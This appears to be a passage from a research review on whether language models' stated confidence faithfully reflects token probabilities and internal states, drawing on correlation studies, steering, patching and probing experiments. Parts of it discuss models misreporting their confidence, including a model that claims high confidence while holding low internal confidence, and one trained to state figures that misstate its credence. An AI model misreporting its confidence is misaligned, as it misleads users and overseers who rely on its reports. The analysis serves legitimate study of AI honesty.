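All six models are now several generations old. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training with human feedback may explain the rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although GPT-4 differed from the earlier models in other ways too. The low values for Phi-2 and Zephyr-7B are weaker evidence of misreported confidence than they seem, because both models sometimes failed to pick one of the six levels of certainty and so didn't report their confidence at all. In the printed examples, Phi-2 lists several levels at once and Zephyr repeats the answer options.

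The correlation also depends on how researchers ask the model for its confidence. For the RLHF version of GPT-3, the full certainty prompt gave a correlation of 0.40 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.29 for a plain numerical scale. On OpenBookQA, the full prompt gave 0.26 and the plain scale gave 0.37. The token probabilities come from the earlier prompt that produced the answer, so these differences presumably come from the stated confidence alone.

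### Averages and individual questions

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a much larger comparison of 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. When the researchers averaged stated confidence and token probability for each combination of model, task and prompt, the averages correlated at 0.48. Across the individual questions within each combination, the correlation averaged only 0.135.

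The higher figure mostly reflects a difference between two kinds of model. Instruction-tuned models had an average token confidence of about 0.88, while base models had about 0.57 or 0.60, depending on the prompt. Instruction-tuned models also tended to state higher confidence. Pooling the two groups therefore produces a positive correlation even if there is little relationship within either group. The correlation was 0.26 among the base models' averages and about zero among the instruction-tuned models' averages.

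Across individual questions, the order of the two groups was reversed. The mean correlation was 0.172 for instruction-tuned models and 0.118 for base models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This doesn't contradict the correlation between averages, which shows whether models and tasks with high token confidence also have high stated confidence. Only the correlation across questions measures whether a model states less confidence in the answers to which it gives a lower probability, which is what someone needs to know when deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

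The other two tasks required free answers, so Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, computed from five samples. On TriviaQA, the instruction-tuned version had the higher correlation in nine of ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models. Correlations for the instruction-tuned versions ranged from 0.15 to 0.59, and most were far above the 0.172 average for option probabilities. Semantic entropy may be a better measure of these models' uncertainty, but the different tasks could also explain the gap. On CoQA, where the questions are about a passage of text, most correlations were close to zero.

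### Association, size and calibration

A correlation doesn't measure how close two sets of numbers are. If a model's token probabilities were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and it stated 90%, 95% and 100%, the correlation would be perfect, although every stated confidence would be at least 30 points above the token probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure association, agreement in size and calibration separately. Their instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher association than the base models but did worse on the other two measures. The distance between stated and token confidence was 0.27 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.24 for the base models, and the calibration error of stated confidence was 0.29 against 0.19.

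Other studies have found different mismatches between stated confidence and token probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that, in the five small models it covers, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above average token confidence on the same questions. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the averages were close, but the correlations were mostly weak or negative. A model could produce that pattern by stating about 80% confidence on every question while its token probabilities averaged 0.8.

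Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from internal confidence to text. If a model says "9" whether its token probability is 0.70 or 0.99, the reader can't tell the two cases apart. Their regressions support this description, since stated confidences that were more spread out tended to correlate better with token probabilities, though they also tended to be further from them in size. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the average correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22, and the standard deviation of the 14-billion-parameter base models' 0-to-10 ratings fell from 1.23 to 0.71. These are associations across models and tasks, and the researchers don't claim that more spread would by itself improve the correlation.

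They also put irrelevant sentences before the questions, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy." In three base models, this raised average stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.65 out of 10 and lowered the correlation from 0.27 to 0.18. Telling a model that it was a genius, or that its last answer was full of mistakes, also raised stated confidence and lowered the correlation. An instruction to report the softmax probabilities from the final layer did not significantly change either.

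The toaster result is good evidence that something other than uncertainty about the answer affects the reports. The channel metaphor also suggests that the reports transmit token probability, or whatever it stands for. Zhang and colleagues decline to treat token probability as ground truth. Without that assumption, a low correlation needn't mean that information was lost, because the stated confidence could have come from a different source.

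### Two weak signals in machine translation

Translation gives an unusually detailed comparison because people can mark exactly which words are wrong. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, used such annotations for English texts that Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B had translated into five languages. They took the probability of each token and the entropy of the model's distribution at that point. They also asked the models about their confidence in five ways, without telling them that the translations were their own. The averages for two of the five ways, with Aya's result first and Llama's second, were:

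| Measure | Error detection (F1) | ECE | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.15, 0.10 | – |
| Entropy | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.06, 0.05 | – |
| A number for each word | 0.13, 0.16 | 0.26, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.16 |
| A verbal label for each word | 0.10, 0.17 | 0.12, 0.09 | 0.05, 0.12 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors a method finds with the share of its error flags that are correct. Every method beat random guessing, which scored 0.04 and 0.06, but none performed well. Confidence numbers given for each word correlated best with token probability, though even those correlations were tiny. Stated confidence still detected errors about as well as token probability did.

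If one signal were a noisy copy of the other, it would be a little surprising for the copy to predict errors as well as the original. Two separate, weak predictors of the same errors would produce much the same pattern as the one observed. For example, if each signal correlated at 0.3 with whether a word is right, and they had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

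Marashian and colleagues think that competition between wordings contributes to the disagreement, since a model can split probability between "big" and "large" even when it is confident that both are right.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the measurements. The researchers gave every token in a word the same stated confidence, which can't reflect the differences in probability between tokens, and later tokens in a word usually have higher probabilities than the first. The models also stated their confidence only in multiples of 0.1, and nearly all of Aya's values were multiples of 0.2.

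### Which signal is the better guide to knowledge

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, had four models answer factual questions that people had typed into Google and add "certain" or "uncertain". They also computed the average log probability of each answer's tokens. To compare this with a one-word report, they chose a cutoff that worked best on a fifth of the questions and counted answers above it as certain. Their main measure, alignment, is the share of answers that are either certain and right or uncertain and wrong:

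| Model | Stated | Token probability | Always "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that token probability reflects what a model knows more accurately than its stated reports do, provided that there are similar questions on which to choose the cutoff. The last column shows the models' error rates, which I added to their results because a model that called every answer uncertain would get an alignment equal to its error rate. Llama 2 was wrong 70% of the time, and the cutoff labeled 88% of its answers uncertain, so most of its 28-point advantage for token probability could come from labeling nearly everything uncertain. There was no comparable step to adjust the stated reports to the difficulty of the questions.

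Rank correlation allows a fairer comparison because it doesn't require a cutoff. Token probability had a higher rank correlation with correctness than the one-word report in six of eight combinations of model and question set. For ChatGPT on questions about celebrities' parents, the correlations were 0.58 for token probability and 0.18 for the one-word report. This is reasonable evidence that token probability contained more information about correctness in these models, although a report with only two possible values can convey less information to begin with.

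Stated confidence and token probability correlated at 0.13 to 0.38. When the researchers sorted the answers by token probability, divided them into ten equal groups and correlated the group averages, most of the correlations were far higher. ChatGPT's rose from 0.22 to 0.95 on the Google questions.

A weak trend can produce a jump like that. Suppose a model calls 70% of its answers certain in the group with the lowest token probabilities, 72% in the next group, and so on up to 88% in the tenth. Across the ten groups, the rank correlation between average token probability and average stated confidence is 1. Across individual answers it is only about 0.14, because the model calls most answers certain in every group. The grouped correlation therefore shows that a trend exists, but not how well token probability predicts the stated confidence of a single answer.

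### What a low correlation can mean

A correlation of 0.135 for individual questions fits at least four different situations:

- The model has a definite degree of confidence, token probability captures it, and the model states something else.
- The stated confidence is fine, but token probability is a poor measure of confidence, for example because it is split among different wordings.
- The two signals measure different things, and both may do so well.
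- The signals agree, but the values are too similar to one another for a correlation to show it.

Researchers who treat token probability as the ground truth have already chosen the first of these. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) provides some evidence for the third. It found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probability didn't show this pattern.

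The fourth is easy to overlook. Suppose a model gives five answers token probabilities of 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 and states 98% confidence every time. Each stated confidence is within two percentage points of the token probability, but the correlation is undefined because the stated confidence never varies. Values like these are common. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state almost maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Reward training can also push token probabilities towards 1, and Zhang and colleagues found that the larger instruction-tuned models often had token confidences close to 1.

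Random error lowers correlations too. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked on this problem in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904). If two quantities have a true correlation $r_{\text{true}}$ but the measurements are noisy, the expected correlation between the measurements is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_X R_Y}.$$

Here $R_X$ and $R_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. A measurement's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't noise. Researchers can estimate it by measuring the same thing twice with equivalent methods and correlating the results. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, the observed correlation would be 0.8 × √0.12, or about 0.28, so a strong relationship would look weak. This shrinkage is called attenuation, and Spearman (1910) complained that uncorrected correlations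 depend partly on "the mere efficiency with which they happen to have been measured".

Estimates of the reliability of stated confidence vary widely. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.126 between the confidences that models stated in two different formats. *Look It Up* (2025) reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and a Claude Sonnet model, but its two requests were nearly identical and both asked for a number between 0 and 1. The robustness scores above 0.9 that Xia and colleagues found don't resolve this discrepancy, because they measure how far a confidence moves, not whether the answers keep the same ranking by confidence. A movement of 0.05 is small on a scale from 0 to 1 but large if every stated confidence lies between 0.90 and 1.

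The estimated true correlation depends heavily on which of these reliability estimates is used. If token probability has a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.135 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.43 when the reliability of stated confidence is 0.126, but only 0.16 when it is 0.86. The values 0.126 and 0.86 come from other models and questions, so neither is an estimate for the 30 models. Knowing which is closer would require measuring reliability in the same experiment.

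The formula assumes that the errors are random and unrelated, which may be false here. An awkwardly worded question could lower both stated confidence and token probability, which would raise the observed correlation. The reliability of token probability also depends on what counts as an equivalent measurement. Repeating the same calculation gives almost the same number, but Kim and Kang found that a different scoring context can change which answers rank highest.

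In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker summarizes earlier advice that correcting a correlation for attenuation doesn't improve the measurements themselves. If a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.28, the model may have a consistent tendency to report its token probability, but each percentage it states is still noisy.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long had to test measures without a ground truth. They can't look up a child's true level of honesty, for example, so they compare imperfect measures with each other. Campbell and Fiske (1959) set out how to do this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with a different method of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of other traits.

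Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test score reflects both a trait and a method, and that researchers can separate the two only by measuring several traits with several methods. In one dataset they discuss, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The courtesy ratings correlated at 0.74 with the honesty ratings but at only 0.13 with the word-association scores for courtesy, so the scores depended far more on the method than on the trait.

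Correlations between stated confidence and token probability are what Campbell and Fiske call a fragment, with "two methods and one trait". To see what is missing, suppose researchers add a second trait, how familiar an answer is. The model could rate familiarity in words, and the answer's probability after a generic text, without the question, could serve as a token measure of it. Here are some invented results:

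| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence and token confidence | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence and token familiarity | 0.28 |
| Stated confidence and stated familiarity | 0.60 |
| Token confidence and token familiarity | 0.55 |

Stated confidence agrees almost as well with a token score that ignores the question (second row) as it does with token probability (first row), which undermines the modest agreement in the first row. Confidence and familiarity correlate at 0.60 when the model states both but at 0.28 when one of them is a token score, so a good part of the 0.60 probably comes from measuring both the same way.

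Something like this may have happened in the study of 30 models. One task, Ruin Names, asks which misspelling of an artist's or film's name is funny. Accuracy was fairly low, but stated confidence correlated well with token probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have reflected how familiar the names looked.

The same model can also give different results under different methods. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) describes three Gemma 3 models whose choices to keep or withdraw an answer, and to bet on it, were informative about whether the answer was correct. On MMLU, the same models' stated confidence percentages had AUROCs of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.57, at or slightly above chance. The two methods were tested on different questions, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

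A fair test of agreement would need more than one request for confidence and more than one scoring context, so that researchers could estimate both reliabilities. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends repeating the same prompt as well as rewording it, and warns that setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make repetition unnecessary. The test would also need:

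- a token score that adds up different wordings of the same answer;
- questions on which both signals vary;
- measures of other traits, such as familiarity and answer length, by both methods;
- separate results for association, size and calibration.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) already uses a multitrait-multimethod matrix and a correction for attenuation to study how models describe their own behaviour. The studies of stated confidence and token probability described here use neither method.

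### High correlations and question difficulty

Question difficulty can produce a high correlation between stated confidence and token probability because it can affect both. A model can learn from its training text that people sound less sure about obscure dates than about capital cities, and then state lower confidence on hard questions without any access to its own token probabilities.

Kumar and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.42 between GPT-4's stated confidence and its token probability. Question easiness alone could produce this correlation if it correlated at 0.65 with each signal (0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42).

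Researchers can remove the effect of difficulty if they have a measure of it, such as how often other models answer the question correctly. If $r_{XY}$ is the correlation between the two signals, and $r_{XD}$ and $r_{YD}$ are their correlations with difficulty, the correlation that remains is

$$r_{XY \cdot D} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XD}\,r_{YD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XD}^2)(1-r_{YD}^2)}}.$$

If question easiness has a correlation of 0.65 with both stated confidence and token probability, then an observed correlation of 0.42 between the two falls to about zero after controlling for easiness. An observed correlation of 0.60 falls to about 0.31, which would be more interesting, though other shared causes could still explain the remaining correlation.

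This concern is especially serious for Kumar and colleagues' study because their certainty prompt contained everything GPT-4 needed to rate the answer, so another model could have rated it too. If that model's ratings tracked GPT-4's token probabilities just as well, as Song, Hu and Mahowald found for nearly identical models in grammar, the correlation of 0.42 would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

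The same problem affects reasoning models, whose written reasoning anyone can read. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports strong positive correlations between stated confidence and a different token measure, which is the total probability of words that tend to appear in successful reasoning minus the total probability of words that tend to appear in failed reasoning. Those probabilities may reveal how well the reasoning is going, but the text itself may too, as Podolak and Verma found when a second model read the reasoning traces.

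*Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) distinguishes models whose confidence reports vary informatively across questions from models whose reports don't. It appropriately leaves open whether the information in those reports comes from introspection or from learned regularities.

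## Evidence from inside the model

A weak correlation between stated confidence and token probability could mean that a model reports its token probabilities badly, or that it doesn't use them to form its report. With an open model, researchers can investigate which is true by recording the activations between a question and the stated confidence, changing some of them, and seeing whether the stated confidence changes.

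### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists have two kinds of theory about confidence in decisions. In first-order theories, confidence is read from the same signal that produced the decision. For example, someone judging whether dots on a screen drift left or right feels confident if the evidence for one direction is much stronger than for the other. In second-order theories, a separate process evaluates the decision using partly different information. A second-order system can therefore notice a mistake just after committing to it, which a purely first-order system can't do because whatever misled the decision also sets the confidence.

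*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a study from Google DeepMind, applies this distinction to language models. On a first-order account, stated confidence is a readout of the answer's token probabilities, so a large mismatch between the two suggests a faulty readout. On a second-order account, the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question, so the two can differ without any fault. This evaluation can be biased. People tend to become more confident in an option because they chose it, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar effect in language models when an answer appeared in the model's own turn.

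### Where stated confidence forms

The DeepMind researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions in a few words. A second prompt contained the question and Gemma's answer, followed by a newline, a list of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and "Confidence:". No position in the model can use text that comes after it, so the activations at the newline can't depend on the request for a rating. If changing those activations changes the rating, the model has started to assess its answer before being asked to. If it works out its confidence only on request, changing them should make little difference.

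They tested this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activations for 25 answers with the lowest ratings from the average for 25 with the highest. Adding the direction at the newline raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the newline. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction isn't simply the difference between right and wrong answers.

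In patching, researchers damage a model's input and then restore one piece of the original processing. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages from other questions lowered Gemma's confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original activation at the newline in layer 25 alone recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none.

Swapping moves an activation from one question to another. When a high-confidence answer received the newline activation of a low-confidence one, its rating fell, even though the text of the question and answer hadn't changed. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between answers with similar ratings controlled for the disruption that any foreign activation causes. This is probably the most convincing of the experiments, because the swaps transferred a level of confidence rather than the content of a particular answer.

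Attention blocking stops one position from taking information from another. With a shortened prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the final colon's access to the newline changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Blocking the newline's access to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that Gemma gathers information about its confidence at the newline and retrieves it when it produces a rating.

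The results are less clear with the full prompt. Blocking the final colon's access to the newline had no effect, perhaps because the information can travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. Blocking every later token's access to the answer changed 70% of the ratings, and 40% still changed when only the newline kept its access. So the newline carries a good part of the information, but later tokens seem to take some directly from the answer, and many of them come after the request for a rating begins. The experiments are evidence against the final colon working out the confidence by itself. But they don't show that the whole assessment is finished at the newline, and the researchers describe retrieval as the dominant route rather than the only one.

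The prompt also begins with a notice that Gemma will see a question and an answer it gave earlier. That notice might be enough to trigger an evaluation, so the assessment may be less spontaneous than it looks.

The newline also mattered in a smaller Qwen model, and for Gemma on mathematics problems and MMLU. Magistral Small, a reasoning model, was a partial exception. Patching and swapping worked at the newline, but replacing its activation with an average had no effect. Information about confidence built up along the reasoning trace and peaked at its last token, so it was probably also available at other positions.

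### What token probabilities leave unexplained

The activations at the colon before an answer produce the probabilities for the answer's first token. If stated confidence were a readout of those probabilities, changing these activations should change the confidence rating. Steering, patching and averaging at the colon had no effect on the rating, but the same interventions at the newline changed it on the same questions.

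This is direct evidence against one first-order account, but only for the first token. The probabilities of later tokens come from positions inside the answer, which this test did not alter. Steering at the answer's last token did change the ratings.

In a second test, the researchers summarized the token log probabilities of the whole answer in six ways: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Activations at the newline explained a further 38%.

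Some of the unexplained variation is noise in the ratings. Gemma rated the same answers twice, with the instructions in a different place, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63. If that is their reliability, Spearman's correction raises the correlation between the six summaries and the ratings from 0.32 to 0.32 / √0.63, or about 0.40. The summaries would still explain only 16% of the variation, so the token probabilities used in the usual faithfulness test seem to play a minor part in Gemma's ratings.

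The 38% needs careful interpretation because a regression on thousands of activations is far more flexible than a regression on six numbers, although the researchers tested both on questions they hadn't used for fitting. Information also passes through the newline on its way to the rating, so the newline's activations would predict the rating whatever they represented. The researchers call the extra information a richer evaluation of the answer. If the ratings include one, it didn't make them a better guide to correctness overall than the mean log probability, which separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for Gemma's ratings.

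All six summaries also describe a single string. If Gemma divided its probability between "the United States" and "USA", the total might explain the ratings better than either string's probability does, but the study doesn't test this. Its results therefore count strongly against the view that stated confidence is a readout of the answer's own token probabilities, but less strongly against first-order accounts in general.

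### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Token probabilities may still matter when a model has to act on its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability of the chosen option and rescaled it with a temperature that improved calibration. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

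GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its token confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty, their topic or how easy the answers were to look up. When confidence was 0.1 lower, the chance of abstaining was about 12 percentage points higher. The first round had no option to abstain, so the confidence score can't simply have measured reluctance to answer.

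To test causation, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. They computed the difference in activations between questions on which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining and questions on which the two were close in probability, then added it to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

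This effect is very large, but it is partly built into the method. Gemma always picked the most probable option, and option 5 was to abstain, so it abstained whenever "5" was more probable than every real answer. Without steering, the most probable real answer had an average probability of 0.37, and abstaining had 0.25. A direction that widens this margin has to reduce abstention, whether it represents confidence in an answer or just a tendency to give one.

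Kumaran and colleagues also estimate that 67% of the steering effect came from shifting confidence away from abstaining and towards the real answers, and 26% from a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. The first figure has the same problem, because their measure of shifted confidence includes the probability of abstaining. Steering towards high confidence also made the answers Gemma gave slightly less accurate (53.7% against 59.2%), as one would expect if steering made Gemma answer more questions without making it better at answering them.

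The predictions from the first round are better evidence that models use something like token confidence. They also held up when the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain below a given confidence. Its earlier token confidence influenced the decision about as much as the threshold did, although GPT-4o was very cautious. When its token confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time even at a threshold of 46%. Gemma mostly ignored the original instruction, so the researchers had to choose one of 20 paraphrases to get a usable result.

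Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after accounting for token confidence. Token confidence likewise predicted abstention after accounting for stated confidence, and the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token confidence did, so its influence on abstention can't come from accuracy alone. This is evidence that stated confidence reflects something the model uses, and that token probability doesn't fully capture it.

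The two studies got different results at the position just before the answer. For trivia questions without options, activations there explained only about 20% of the variation in stated confidence. For questions with four options, they explained 39% of that variation and 58% of the variation in token confidence. This is probably because a model that has read the options can assess them before it answers, whereas in the trivia study the answer hasn't appeared yet. Kumaran and colleagues could decode almost nothing about either kind of confidence at the end of the question, before the options.

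They describe both measures as partial readouts of a richer internal state, and say that their results are consistent with a second-order account but don't establish it. This seems right, because a single state that feeds both readouts could fit either theory, depending on whether that state selects the answer.

### Directions for accuracy and for stated confidence

If a model's accuracy and its stated confidence both came from one internal state, we might expect the activations that predict them to overlap. Miao and Ungar looked for this overlap in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model answered correctly, and trained a probe to predict that rate from the model's activations. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when it had to rate itself without answering the question.

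In the Qwen2.5-7B base model, the two probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions. Each probe is a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its likely accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

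They also showed that a direction for stated confidence controls the reports. These are the average confidences, in percent, that the models stated on MMLU:

| Model | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.8 | 60.0 | 97.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 48.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.2 | 66.6 | 77.0 |

A direction from mathematics problems also worked on other kinds of questions, and directions from the base models worked on their instruction-tuned versions.

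The right angle between the probes is weaker evidence of separation than it sounds. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the two probes' scores is

$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}.$$

The correlation between two probes' scores equals their cosine similarity only if the activations are uncorrelated and vary equally. Suppose two activations have the same variance and correlate at 0.9. A probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second have a cosine similarity of 0, but their scores correlate at 0.9. The two probes being compared here were also trained on different prompts, one that asked only for an answer and one that asked only for a rating, which could explain some of the difference.

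Miao and Ungar found a direction for stated confidence by subtracting the model's average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and found a direction for accuracy in the same way. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the two directions had a similarity of up to 0.26. When the model had to answer and rate itself in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so activations typical of high stated confidence resembled those typical of wrong answers. Steering confidence upwards under this prompt also made the answers less accurate.

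Many studies of stated confidence, including the one by Kim and Kang, use this kind of prompt. If the result holds for larger models, asking for an answer and a confidence together may make the confidence reports worse. The result also means that no single angle describes how confidence and accuracy are related inside the model.

### Neurons that change confidence but not the answer

Language models have internal components dedicated to adjusting token probabilities. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examines "entropy neurons" in the final layer of several small models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. These neurons have large output weights, which suggests that they matter, but they barely change any logit directly.

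They work through normalization. Just before a model computes its logits, it divides its activations by their standard deviation $s$. Leaving out some details, the logits are

$$z = \frac{Wx}{s},$$

where $x$ is the vector of activations and $W$ is the matrix that turns it into one score per token. $W$ almost ignores a few directions in $x$, about a dozen out of 768 in the smallest GPT-2. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Their output therefore adds next to nothing to $Wx$ but increases $s$, so all the logits shrink by the same factor.

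Entropy neurons flatten the output distribution as raising the temperature would, so the order of the tokens stays the same. Stolfo and colleagues fixed these neurons at their average values and found that this changed the spread of the distribution a good deal but rarely changed the predicted token. When a text repeats itself, the neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue, which limits its loss when the repetition stops.

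This gives some support to token probability. The model learned this adjustment, whereas the temperature setting that worried Keeling and Street is chosen by the user and changes the probabilities from outside. The adjustment suggests that training gave these models a way to regulate how confident their predictions are, separately from what they predict.

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that regulate a model's confidence about the next token. Some of them push the whole distribution towards or away from the general frequency of each token, which the models fall back on when unsure. This could shift probability from a rare name to common words without the model having any more doubt about the fact. Two answers with the same support from the rest of the network could also get different probabilities because the final layer scaled them differently.

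### Whether a probe would be a better ground truth

Probes don't directly measure a model's confidence either, because researchers have to train them on labels, and nobody has labels for how confident a model really is. A probe's score doesn't depend on how the model phrases its answer or talks about confidence, but it does depend on the labels. A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers estimates accuracy, while one trained on stated confidence predicts what the model will report. Miao and Ungar trained both kinds on the same model and got different scores. Calling the accuracy probe's score "what the model knows" is an interpretation of the labels they chose.

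A probe can also succeed by detecting the type of question. Suppose a model gets 90% of geography questions right and 40% of chemistry questions, and a test has equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only the subject and outputs 0.9 or 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.77, without using any information about the particular answer. If the model's stated confidence differed from the probe's output, the stated confidence might be the more sensible estimate.

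Information that a probe can decode needn't affect what the model does. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, probes could predict correctness and stated confidence from positions where steering had no effect, including the token right after the newline. Probe results also depend on the position and layer of the activations, with AUROCs ranging from 0.619 to 0.837 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model of *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*.

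What a probe's score measures can also change during a conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then applied it unchanged after the user had replied. When the user asked trivia questions again, Qwen2.5-7B repeated 81 wrong answers, and the probe's score rose on nearly all of them. The score also rose when the model switched to the correct answer and fell when the model abandoned a correct one. In this model, the score seemed to track whether the model would keep its current answer more than whether that answer was true.

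Three other signals from the same conversations behaved differently. Stated confidence fell during a conversation, even when accuracy held steady or improved. The length-normalized probability of the answer often rose, apparently because the model repeated itself more fluently. P(True) barely changed unless the user proposed a wrong answer, and it fell by 0.85 on average when the model switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one.

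Tran argues that measures which respond to different things can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence. That is a little too strong, because measures of the same quantity can have different biases. The text before a second answer is also different, so the probe may have been reading activations unlike those it was trained on. The probe result is also fragile. It held up on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B, and results from Llama-3-8B supported it after the answers were cleaned up, but it failed for four other models. Still, the disagreement among the signals is a good reason not to treat any one of them as ground truth just because of its name.

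A probe that predicts correctness on new questions can still help a user identify which answers to distrust, even if it doesn't measure a belief. To serve as a standard for honesty, it must measure a state that the model has and uses, because a report can't misrepresent a state that the model doesn't have or doesn't use. Mahaut and colleagues also found that some probe scores change with the wording of a question, so using a probe doesn't automatically solve the problem of stability either.

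### Limits of the interventions

The experiments that directly change stated confidence cover a few open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Most answers were a few words or a single number, and most of the models answered without reasoning first. The DeepMind researchers also kept the wording of each confidence prompt fixed, so nobody knows whether an instruction to sound cautious would change the state at the newline or only how the model expresses it. Frontier models in 2026 are much larger and usually reason at length, and Magistral's results suggest that their confidence may not be located in one place.

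Most of the effects are partial. One position in one layer recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, which is a lot for such a small intervention, but other sources may also contribute, possibly including token probabilities. Blocking attention is also more reliable for finding a route than for ruling one out, since information may have passed between the positions in earlier layers.

Steering could also put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. The DeepMind researchers checked for this and report that the steered activations stayed within their natural range. Their figures support this for the weaker setting, but at the stronger one, the similarity to the original activations was between 0.992 and 0.995, slightly below the natural range, which starts at about 0.997. The swaps avoid most of this problem because they use activations that occurred naturally.

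The most serious limit of these experiments is that they can't show whether a model reports its confidence honestly. To find the direction for confidence, the DeepMind researchers and Miao and Ungar compared cases in which the model stated high confidence with cases in which it stated low confidence. This is a good way to find what causes the statements. But if a model internally had little confidence in an answer and regularly claimed to have a lot, the method would find whatever produced the claim. Detecting the misreport would take some other sign of the low confidence, such as a choice the model made when something depended on the answer.

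## Other benchmarks: correctness, repeated sampling and the model's own choices

Researchers can test a model's reported confidence without relying on token probability. They can compare it with whether the model's answer is correct, with the answers the model gives when asked the same question many times, or with what the model does when something depends on its answer. Reported confidence can match one of these benchmarks but not another, so the choice of benchmark determines what the test measures.

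### A sincerely overconfident model

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of 100 answers, states 90% confidence every time and gets 60 right. It reports its credence exactly, but its calibration error is 0.30, and anyone who relied on the 90% would be badly misled. A second model has the same credences and also gets 60 right, but training has taught it to write "60%" after questions of this type. Its calibration error is zero, although every report misstates its credence.

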